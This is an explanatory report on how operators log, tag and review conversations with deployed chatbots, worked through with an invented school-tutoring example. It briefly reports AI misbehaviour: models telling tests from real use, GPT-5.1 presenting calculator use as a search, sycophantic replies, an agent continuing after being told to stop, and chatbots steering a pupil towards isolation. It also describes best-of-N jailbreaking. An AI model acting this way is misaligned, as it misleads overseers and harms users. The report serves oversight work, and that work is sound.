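# Logging and Reviewing the Conversations of Deployed AI Systems

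## How conversations with deployed AI systems are logged and reviewed

Conversation logging means storing what people type to an AI chatbot and what the chatbot replies. During review, software flags logged conversations that may have gone wrong, staff read some of them, and someone then helps the user or fixes the product. Companies that build AI models do this, as do businesses and public bodies that run a chatbot on someone else's model. Both kinds of organisation are called operators.

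The unit of review is the exchange, which is one user message and the system's reply. The log is the stored record of exchanges and their circumstances. A failure is an output that is harmful, wrong or against the product's own rules, or a missed response to someone in danger. A polite and accurate reply can still be a failure if it overlooks that danger.

Engineers have long monitored running software, but the methods for monitoring AI systems are new. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the American standards institute NIST, and found no trusted guidelines for monitoring these systems. One participant told them, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

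### Why operators read real conversations

Before release, an operator tests a chatbot by giving it a set of prompts and marking the replies. These tests cover only the situations that the people who wrote or chose the prompts thought of. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychological risk in chatbot conversations, describes such testing as "finite by design". Rao and colleagues point out that the same input can also produce different outputs. One good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence about how the chatbot will answer once it is in use.

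Tests can also mislead because models can often distinguish them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2 sorted conversations into tests and real traffic. It labelled almost 100% of the traditional test material as tests, against 5.4% of the real traffic. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the test result overstates how well it behaves in real use.

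In spring 2025 OpenAI had a public failure of this kind when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In May, OpenAI said that part of the cause was probably a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. These clicks evidently could not replace reading what the model wrote. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said its behavioural tests before launch had "generally looked good". As Willison read it, OpenAI had trusted automated tests and trials on live users over the hands-on impressions of its testers.

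In a later case, GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This behavior is odd enough that developers probably wouldn't have thought to test for it in advance.

Better tests can narrow the gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. They searched these replies for misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. An audit of the simulated replies would also have exposed calculator hacking before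 release.

This weakens the case for review less than it appears to, because the same method forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. The simulation also starts from logged conversations, so an operator that kept no log would have no conversations of its own to replay.

### One exchange, five stages

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot tutors secondary-school pupils. A 14-year-old pastes in a paragraph of history homework, asks for a spelling check, and adds, "not that it matters, I won't be here next term". The chatbot corrects two words and doesn't respond to the remark.

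The system first writes the message and the reply to the log, with the time, a code for the pupil's account and the model version. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend storing much more, including the documents the system retrieved and the outputs of its safety detectors. An engineer who has only the text of a bad reply may be unable to work out what produced it.

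The second stage is tagging, in which a program called the tagger attaches labels such as "self-harm" or "wrong answer" to the exchange. A tag becomes a flag when it puts the exchange in the queue for human review or triggers an alert. Microsoft runs classifiers over both prompts and replies in Azure OpenAI, its service for offering OpenAI's models to other businesses, and assigns each harm a category and a severity level. A tagger can also be a language model with written instructions. Williams and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 label the last reply in each conversation. The pupil's remark is hard for either kind of tagger to label because the same words could describe moving house or a crisis. Suppose the tagger flags it.

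Staff usually don't have time to read everything that is flagged, so someone must then select what to read. Microsoft samples the flagged material and by default has another AI model review the samples first. An employee may read an exchange if the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold or is unavailable. For the school chatbot, staff simply read half of what the tagger flags.

At the fourth stage, a person judges whether a failure took place. The reader who opens the pupil's exchange will also want to see the earlier ones. A message from last week about a new house in another town would nearly settle the question, while several weeks of messages about not sleeping would suggest the opposite. *MonitrLLM* (2026) shows how much such context can matter. The study examined 194 conversations in which users had rated the result and found a failure in 45 of them. The researchers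 could identify most of these failures only by reading the transcript alongside the user's note on how things had turned out. The most common type, with 15 cases, was a reply that misread or reframed the request, and only 7 cases were factual errors.

Some operators give this stage to a machine as well. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a separate, more powerful model examines the conversations, so that the deployed model never judges its own work. For each case the examining model fills in a record:

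- what the user actually requested
- which path the system selected
- what it did or promised at the important turns
- whether that broke a rule
- whether the evidence suffices to support the judgement
- what kind of defect occurred, with its likely cause and a suggested fix

A human reader could use the same list. For the pupil's remark, the question about evidence matters most. The transcript may not be enough to answer it, in which case an adult should ask her.

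The last stage is action, either an alert to a person or a repair to the system. Here the alert goes to the safeguarding lead, the member of the school's staff responsible for acting on risks to a child. Engineers make the repair, which according to Natanzi and Tang may mean changing the prompts, the safety policies, the filters on retrieved material or the version of the model. The repair can only help people who write something similar later, so any help for this pupil has to come from the alert. Operators do not always prepare for either. A participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

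### Blocking an output and reviewing it

Blocking happens earlier, while the system is still handling the request. Microsoft's filters, which it calls guardrails, check both the user's prompt and the model's reply. When either exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence or self-harm, the service stops the request and returns an error that names the category. Microsoft separately monitors for abuse by looking for suspicious patterns of use, and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review.

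Blocking can prevent harm, which reviewing a delivered reply cannot do. But a filter has to work immediately, without a human reader, and only on the kinds of content it was built to recognise. A reviewer has time to weigh earlier messages, notice a pattern across weeks, and find a type of failure for which no filter exists. In the pupil's case, a filter that looks for harmful text would have found nothing to block, because the reply consisted of corrected spelling and the failure was in what it left out.

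Real-time filtering and later review can inform each other. In Azure OpenAI, the classifiers' results contribute to the later search for patterns of abuse. Review can also uncover mistaken blocks, such as a filter that keeps refusing ordinary biology questions. But Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists real-time enforcement separately from identifying new misuses, and the British government's product safety standards for schools in England, *Generative AI*, set out filtering and the logging of prompts and responses as separate duties.

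### Users' misconduct and the system's failures

Operators review conversations for two different purposes, and a pipeline that serves one may do little for the other. Microsoft monitors for customers who break its code of conduct. Its scoring factors in how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to get round the safety rules are one sign of intent. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. In severe or recurring cases, Microsoft may suspend access.

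None of that would help the pupil, who broke no rule. To find her exchange, an operator has to search for the system's own failures by asking what the user needed and whether the reply provided it. The system in *CARE* searches this way. It also determines whose failure each case was before the case can influence training, because otherwise the model might learn to correct a mistake it never made.

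The fault may also lie outside the model. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) treats the deployed system as a combination of models, prompts, templates, language settings and human review, and focuses on whether operators can keep finding and repairing failures across that system.

The two purposes overlap when a user tries to extract forbidden content and the system supplies it. If the operator records only the user's misconduct, it will warn or suspend the user but leave the system's weakness in place for other users to exploit.

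### Five measures

Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that are failures. One failure among 1,000 exchanges is a prevalence of 0.1%. Coverage is the share of all exchanges that are logged and can be reviewed. If nine of ten exchanges are logged, coverage is 90%.

The other measures describe how well a tagger or a reader performs. Recall is the share of real failures that the tagger or reader catches, so a tagger that flags six out of ten failures has a recall of 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound exchanges that the tagger flags, so a tagger that flags one out of 100 sound exchanges has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are real failures. If a reader opens twenty flagged exchanges and finds one failure, precision is 5%.

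A tagger with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision, meaning that few of its flags are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound exchanges that the tagger flags, and sound exchanges far outnumber failures. Among 1,000 exchanges with a single failure, a tagger with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms. Even if it also catches the failure, only about one flag in eleven is correct.

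### The school chatbot in numbers

The tutoring chatbot is invented, and so are its figures. They are round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in a month | 200,000 |
| Failures among them | 200, a prevalence of 0.1% |
| Coverage of the log | 90% of exchanges and 90% of failures |
| Tagger's recall | 60% |
| Tagger's false-alarm rate | 1% |
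| Share of flagged exchanges that staff read | half |
| Share of failures that staff recognise when they read them | 90% |

Precision is not in the table because it can be calculated from the other figures. The log contains 180 failures, and the tagger flags 108 of them. It also flags about 1,798 of the 179,820 exchanges without a failure, so precision is 108 out of 1,906, or a little under 6%. Staff who read half the flags recognise about 49 of the month's 200 failures.

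Some of the table's assumptions are more optimistic than others. It assumes that failures are no more likely than other exchanges to be missing from the log, and that the half that staff read contains half the flagged failures. A recognition rate of 90% is plausible for a rude reply or a wrong date, but it seems too high for the failures in *MonitrLLM*, most of which could be understood only alongside the user's own account.

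The 0.1% prevalence is the hardest figure to check against real data because it depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *MonitrLLM* found failures in 23.1% of its conversations, but it counted whole conversations rather than single exchanges, and 11 of its 45 failures were cases of dissatisfaction with no specified cause. Calculator hacking, a single, narrowly defined behaviour, occurred at a rate of about 0.035% in GPT-5.4. The rates of the different kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks span four orders of magnitude. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare would occur about once a month in the school chatbot.

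## What a log contains and which conversations are missing from it

Before repairing a failure, an engineer usually tries to reproduce it by giving the same system the same input and checking for a similar reply. The user's message is only part of that input. Natanzi and Tang point out that a harmful instruction can also come from a retrieved document, the memory a system keeps between conversations, or the output of a tool. If the log omits one of these, nobody can rule it out as the cause.

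### What a record needs

For the tutoring chatbot, a full record of one exchange would have ten fields.

| Field | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | It gives the exact words the system had to answer, including pasted text |
| Reply | This is the output they are judging |
| Earlier turns | A remark such as "next term" may only make sense in their light |
| System instructions | The operator's hidden directions to the model, such as "only discuss schoolwork", may have caused the failure |
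| Model version | Engineers must rerun the exchange on the model that wrote the reply |
| Retrieved documents | A wrong answer may come from an outdated worksheet |
| Tool calls | A calculator or search may have returned a bad result |
| Filter decisions | A filter may have blocked or passed the text by mistake |
| Time | It ties the exchange to software updates and to any alert that followed |
| Pseudonymous user code | It links one pupil's exchanges without her name, while the school keeps the key that identifies her |

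A failure can be impossible to explain if the log omits the model version. Suppose the operator introduces a new version gradually, and for two weeks half the pupils get the old version and half get the new one. A month later, a reviewer finds a reply from those two weeks advising a pupil to skip meals before an exam. Engineers send the same conversation to the new version 100 times and never get that advice. Without a record of the version, they can't tell whether the reply came from the old version or was a rare failure of the new one.

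If the old version wrote the reply, the fault is probably gone, but if the new version wrote it, the fault may still be there and be rare. A fault that appears once in 200 replies has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The time of the exchange doesn't show which version wrote the reply, because both were running, so the engineers can't tell whether the failure they found still needs fixing.

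The version also has to be specific, since a company can put a new model behind an old product name. OpenAI lists dated versions for business customers, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and the log should record the dated name. An operator that trains its own models can also trace a fault back to the training run. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from appliedAI Institute, recommends giving each run a unique code that engineers can use to reconstruct how they produced the model.

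### Message, exchange, conversation, history

A reviewer can spot a threat or a slur from a single message, but needs the whole exchange to see that the chatbot ignored the pupil's remark about next term. Other failures develop over a whole conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Each step might look harmless to someone who hadn't seen the instruction.

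A user's history lets a reviewer see patterns across conversations, such as weeks of messages about not sleeping that wouldn't seem worrying individually. It can also expose attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A reviewer who opened only one of them would probably see an oddly worded request and a refusal. Even a user's full history is too narrow to reveal some attacks, because attackers may spread the work over several accounts.

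The choice of unit also changes the failure rate. Suppose the school chatbot's 200,000 monthly exchanges make up 25,000 conversations of eight exchanges each. If its 200 failures all fall in different conversations, 0.8% of conversations contain a failure. If each affected conversation contains four failures, 0.2% do. In both cases 0.1% of exchanges are failures, so two operators who count in different units can't compare their rates directly.

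Longer units depend on the user code and the retention period, which is how long the operator keeps an exchange before deleting it. If that period is 30 days, a reviewer can't see a decline that took a whole school term.

### What the consumer services keep

Consumer services keep most saved chats for a long time. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The exception is the period for Claude's temporary chats, which Anthropic calls incognito chats. It comes from Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*.

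| Service | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Permanent deletion within 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years | 72 hours |
| Claude | The user can delete them at any time | Deletion from storage within 30 days | Generally 30 days |

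All three companies make exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer if it has already removed the link to the user's account, or for security or legal reasons. A court order can suspend deletion altogether, as one did for ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company can store them for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user.

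Temporary chats are therefore in the log at first, but reviewers have little time to read them. If an operator had Google's 72-hour limit and its staff read a sample every Monday, Tuesday's temporary chats would be gone before the next review. Google also allows human reviewers to read temporary chats to protect users and the public, but not to improve its AI. A reviewer may therefore read a temporary chat because it contains a dangerous exchange, but probably not because it contains a wrong answer about the Tudors.

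Signing out creates a partial gap in the log. Google doesn't associate signed-out use of Gemini with an account. The exchange may still be on record, but a reviewer can't connect it with the same person's earlier exchanges, and if it triggers an alert, there is no obvious person to contact.

### Business contracts and unreadable messages

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model company and receive the reply. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for its API, with exceptions for rule enforcement and legal duties. Both companies also offer some customers zero data retention, under which the model company doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI's one exception, which applies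 to every customer, is to keep for manual review any images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for its most capable models and required 30 days of retention. It argued that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, and in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) it called the change "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers". It has since softened the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, to be phased in from autumn 2026. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

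OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Its older safeguards for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, while the new system looks for patterns across related ones. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't see the text unless the customer shares it. Anthropic's alerts also go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find staff to deal with them. A small company that runs a school chatbot may not have staff to spare. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately for customers whose data gets no human review.

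The tutoring chatbot's operator could sign a zero-retention contract with the model company and still record every exchange on its own servers. Its staff could then help the pupil, but the model company would learn about the failure only if they reported it. If the operator keeps no log either, neither organisation can review the exchange.

Encryption can prevent reviewers from reading a log that a company has stored. OpenAI is developing an option in which it stores a customer's text but only the customer has the keys, so OpenAI's reviewers would not be able to read those conversations. A consumer service could also use encryption to prevent its own staff from reading users' conversations.

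If a model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the operator may never receive the text. Others can review the conversations only if the app uploads them, and when someone downloads a model and runs it offline, its developer has no record of what was said.

### Why missing conversations bias the results

If the missing exchanges resembled the recorded ones, a gap in coverage would only leave reviewers with fewer exchanges to read, and they could apply the log's failure rate to the missing ones. The estimate of 20 failures among the school chatbot's 20,000 missing exchanges is based on this assumption.

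But people choose when to use a temporary chat, and they may well choose it for the subjects that trouble them most. If failures are five times as common in the missing exchanges, at 0.5%, the log still contains 180 failures in 180,000 exchanges, but the missing exchanges contain another 100. The month's total is then 280 failures, and the true prevalence is 0.14% rather than the 0.1% found in the log. The log includes only 64% of the failures, even though it still covers 90% of exchanges.

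The size of the error follows from a short formula:

error = share of exchanges missing × (failure rate among the missing − failure rate in the log)

Here that is 10% × (0.5% − 0.1%), or 0.04 percentage points. Reading more of the log doesn't reduce it, because every additional exchange comes from the recorded part. From the log alone, we can conclude only that prevalence is between 0.09%, if none of the missing exchanges were failures, and 10.09%, if all of them were. The upper figure is absurd for a working chatbot, but we need knowledge from outside the log to rule it out.

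Missing conversations can also make the model look worse than it is. Business customers with zero-retention contracts may use it for narrow, well-tested tasks, and the log omits those conversations.

Deletion rules also bias the log. When an operator deletes ordinary traffic after 30 days but keeps flagged exchanges for longer, the conversations that remain from three months ago are mostly those the tagger caught, so staff can't use them to find out what it missed.

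An operator can check whether unlogged exchanges differ from logged ones without storing their text, by running the tagger on each exchange and keeping only the count of flags. The school chatbot's tagger flags about 1.1% of logged exchanges. If it flagged 3% of the unlogged ones, the operator would have good reason to doubt that the two groups were alike. The operator wouldn't know how many of the extra flags were real failures, since the tagger may also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material.

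### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will oblige some organisations to keep logs for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, the provision on record-keeping (online copy by the Future of Life Institute), requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use.

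The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The article does not require the full text of every conversation. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, presents the biometric list as a minimum for high-risk systems in general, but the article's wording doesn't support that.

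For other systems, it is debatable what a log needs to contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, times and model versions, are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures in such work come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. For example, if a teacher approves an AI-generated mark without opening the essay, a log of system events may show only that the mark was approved. The argument is sensible, but the duty it concerns doesn't apply yet, so it hasn't been tested through enforcement.

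Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19 covers providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system, and the software vendor Flux Point Studios quotes the same minimum for them. A company that relied on a supplier's 30-day log would fall well short of that minimum.

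High-risk systems fall into two groups. According to SAIG's timeline of the Act, Annex III covers stand-alone systems in sectors such as education, employment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these sectors. In education, the Act covers uses such as deciding admissions or evaluating what pupils have learned, so the logging duty would probably apply to a chatbot that grades homework but not to one that only explains it. The Act doesn't apply to English schools, but the British government's product standards for them call for logging prompts and responses.

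The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, it delays the part of the Act that contains all three articles until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

Modulos, a compliance software company, explains that the duties apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities, which could include a grading system in a state school, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

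## How exchanges are tagged as possible failures

The school chatbot's log grows by 180,000 exchanges a month, far more than staff can read, so a tagger has to pick out the ones that may contain a failure. The tagger can be a list of words, a trained classifier, or a language model that compares each exchange with written rules.

### Word lists

A word-list tagger compares the text of a message with a list of words and phrases, each with its own tag. If the message contains "kill myself", the program attaches the tag "self-harm". The check takes almost no computing power, and staff can see exactly which phrase triggered the tag.

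A school's word list would probably include "suicide", which would flag essays on *Romeo and Juliet*. It would miss a pupil who wrote that she wouldn't be here next term, because none of those words is alarming by itself. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) attribute both kinds of error to judging a message by its vocabulary rather than by what it does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats". A word list has to treat this message the same way whoever sends it, although it is a warning sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless when an older brother or sister is planning a surprise present.

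*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, found a similar pattern. The filter flagged only 19% of the messages that every annotator labelled hateful. Almost 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words. On another test set, about 73% of its false alarms contained swear words.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people first label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe. A training program then adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score for each category, often between 0 and 1. A text that scores 0.8 for self-harm resembles the unsafe examples more than a text that scores 0.4, but the score doesn't necessarily mean there is an 80% chance of self-harm.

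Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and most of the expense is in the labelling. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a classifier is not given the labellers' policy and has to infer it from their decisions. The operator therefore has to retrain the classifier whenever a rule changes.

Classifiers are typically less reliable on text unlike their training examples. Early chatbot operators had this problem when they borrowed classifiers built for social media. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several on real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of which were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a research model, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct, which is no better than flagging messages at random. A standard model trained on chatbot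 messages caught 68.7%, and 75.9% of its flags were correct.

### Language models that read a policy

A language model can tag exchanges by reading the policy itself. The operator writes down what counts as a failure, with examples and exceptions, and sends this to the model with the exchange. The model reasons about how the rules apply and returns a label. In one format in *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of such taggers, the label is either "safe" or one or more category codes, with a risk score from 0 to 100.

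One rule for the school might read: "Flag any reply that ignores a pupil's hint that they may harm themselves or disappear. Do not flag discussion of characters in set texts." If the rule produces too many false alarms, staff can rewrite it and try again the same day.

This flexibility requires more computing power. The larger of OpenAI's two open policy-reading models needs an H100, a high-end data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. To reduce this load, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as self-harm to select content for the policy-reading model.

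The school's operator could do the same. Suppose its classifier passes on 80% of failures and 10% of sound exchanges. The policy reader then has about 18,100 exchanges to examine instead of 180,000. If it flags 75% of the failures it receives and 10% of the sound exchanges, the combined recall is 60% and the combined false-alarm rate is 1%, as in the running example. The policy reader can't flag a failure that the classifier doesn't pass on, so the classifier needs high recall even if that means many false alarms.

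Policy readers still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the models had to apply several policies at once, they got every policy right for only 44% to 46% of the examples. This measure is strict, since one wrong judgement makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy readers. The models explain their decisions, but the explanations sometimes include rules that are not in the policy, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the tag is right.

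### Designing the tags

A bare "unsafe" tag doesn't show staff who should look at the exchange or how soon. The school's tags could have four parts.

| Part | Example values | What it helps staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Wrong answer, self-harm, isolation, over-reliance | Who should read the exchange |
| Severity | Low, medium, high | How soon they should read it |
| Cause | Pupil, system, both, unclear | Whether to talk to the pupil, repair the system, or both |
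| Confidence | 0 to 1 | Whether the tag should become a flag |

Severity and confidence need separate values. The remark about next term would be very serious if it referred to suicide, but the tagger can't be confident that it does. A single risk score might come out as medium and put the remark in the same queue as a rude reply.

Standard topic lists omit much of what concerns a school. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* describes a project in Singapore that developed its own list from five weeks of real conversations between pupils and a chatbot. Twelve educators tagged 120 conversations, mostly unclear cases, and explained their reasoning in interviews. The project added tags for pupils who used the chatbot as a shortcut, a distraction or a source of emotional support, and one for distress that falls short of self-harm but still needs a teacher's attention. The educators warned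 that the tagger would have to distinguish real distress from stories that pupils invent for fun.

A longer list of tags gives staff more detail, but it also gives the tagger more ways to choose wrongly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, identified 91 specific risks in young people's use of chatbots and grouped them into 11 categories, partly because models handled the broader categories more reliably. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model caught every rule-breaking comment in a test set, but it gave the exact answer, either the right rule or a correct "no rules broken", only 6.2% of the time. In a school, a wrong tag could send a pupil's cry for help to the engineer who corrects history answers.

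Some taggers can also abstain from choosing a tag. *Case as Judge* (2026) counts each abstention as a miss, which is fair if nobody looks at the undecided cases. If staff review them instead, the operator should count them as flags, because they take up reading time.

### One conversation, fully tagged

In another invented conversation, a 13-year-old is preparing a group presentation on Pompeii. She asks for a four-part outline, and the chatbot writes one that dates the eruption to AD 97 instead of AD 79. She then complains that the others in her group never listen to her and asks whether she could do it all herself. The chatbot says working alone is often quicker and offers to help with all four parts. Finally, she writes that she would rather spend lunch talking to it than to them. It replies that it is always there for her and that she doesn't need the group.

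| Text under review | Topic | Severity | Cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1 | Wrong answer | Low | System | 0.95 |
| Exchange 2 | Isolation | Low | Unclear | 0.30 |
| Exchange 3 | Over-reliance | Medium | Both | 0.70 |
| Exchange 3 | Isolation | Medium | System | 0.60 |
| Whole conversation | Isolation | High | System | 0.90 |

The wrong date goes to the engineers. The isolation tag goes to the engineers, because the chatbot should stop giving this advice, and to the safeguarding lead, because the pupil may be lonely.

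### Failures that build up over many turns

The second exchange in that conversation is ordinary study advice when read alone. It becomes worrying only after the chatbot has steered the pupil away from her classmates a second time. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a teenager wants to fit in at school and a chatbot encourages them to withdraw from other pupils. None of the chatbot's messages contains anything explicitly prohibited.

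Adults' conversations can go wrong gradually too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a test built from real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply breaks no requirement but a later one does. *HRGuard* (2026) examines chatbots that help users manipulate people close to them. The replies often sound polite or caring, and the harm comes from the timing, the personal detail and the follow-up. *HRGuard*'s conversations are synthetic, so they are evidence that this kind of failure is possible but not of how common it is.

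The meaning of a message can also depend on earlier ones. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Beyond Simulations*. One user had set up a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

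One remedy is to give the tagger the whole conversation so far after every exchange. For a conversation of eight exchanges, it would then read 36 exchanges in total (1 + 2 + ... + 8) instead of eight. Repeated checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, an eight-exchange conversation with no failures has a 7.7% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

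A classifier that reads the whole conversation can still miss failures. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the full conversation up to each turn. It caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set where testers had tried to provoke harmful replies.

To save money, the operator can tag each exchange immediately and the whole conversation only once, after it ends. It can still catch explicit emergencies quickly, but it will learn of a gradual failure only after the pupil has logged off.

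### Why the user's words are not enough

A tagger that reads only the user's message can't determine whether the reply was a failure. A pupil's question about how to make a weapon is alarming, but the system worked if the chatbot refused to answer. The system can also fail on an innocent question, for example by giving the wrong date when a pupil asks when Vesuvius erupted.

Among 20,000 conversations in the Ash study, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the safety classifier had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of them, so Stamatis and colleagues counted only three failures. An operator that counted every worrying message as a failure would have counted all 80. The users in the other 77 conversations may still have needed help from a person, which is a good reason to tag their messages, but those messages are not evidence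 that the chatbot replied badly.

The tagger should therefore label the message and the reply separately. Yu and colleagues instruct their tagger to assess both the user and the AI. Assessing replies can also require different skills. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that the tagger has to recognise harmful help, agreement with a harmful idea, and specialist jargon. To catch the failure in the "next term" exchange, the tagger would also have to detect that something was missing from the reply.

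### Setting the threshold

A threshold is the score at which a tag becomes a flag. Lowering it catches more failures but also flags more exchanges that contain no failure.

One way to choose a threshold is to collect exchanges that people have judged sound, run the tagger on them, and see how many each possible threshold would flag. Schirmer and colleagues use a method that adds a small correction for the size of the sample. With high scores meaning danger, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

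(sound examples flagged + 1) ÷ (sound examples tested + 1) ≤ highest acceptable false-alarm rate

With 1,000 sound examples and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of the examples. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, provided that the examples resemble later exchanges. For example, exchanges about homework in September may not resemble those from the week before exams.

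An operator can set a limit on missed failures in the same way, but this requires labelled failures, which are much harder to collect. At the school's prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges contain about one failure.

At its current threshold, the school's tagger flags 1,906 exchanges, of which 108 are failures (a precision of 5.7%). The table compares this with the results at a lower and a higher threshold. All the figures are invented.

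| | Lower threshold | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Failures flagged | 144 | 108 | 72 |
| Sound exchanges flagged | 8,991 | 1,798 | 360 |
| All flags | 9,135 | 1,906 | 432 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 5.7% | 16.7% |

The lower threshold flags the most failures, but staff could find the fewest with it. They currently read half the flags, or 953 a month. If they read 953 at random from the 9,135 flags at the lower threshold, only about 15 would be failures, compared with 54 now. At the higher threshold they could read every flag, which would include 72 failures. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if the school can read more flags or pick out the most urgent ones. Thresholds can also differ by topic, and most schools would presumably accept far more false alarms for self-harm than for wrong dates.

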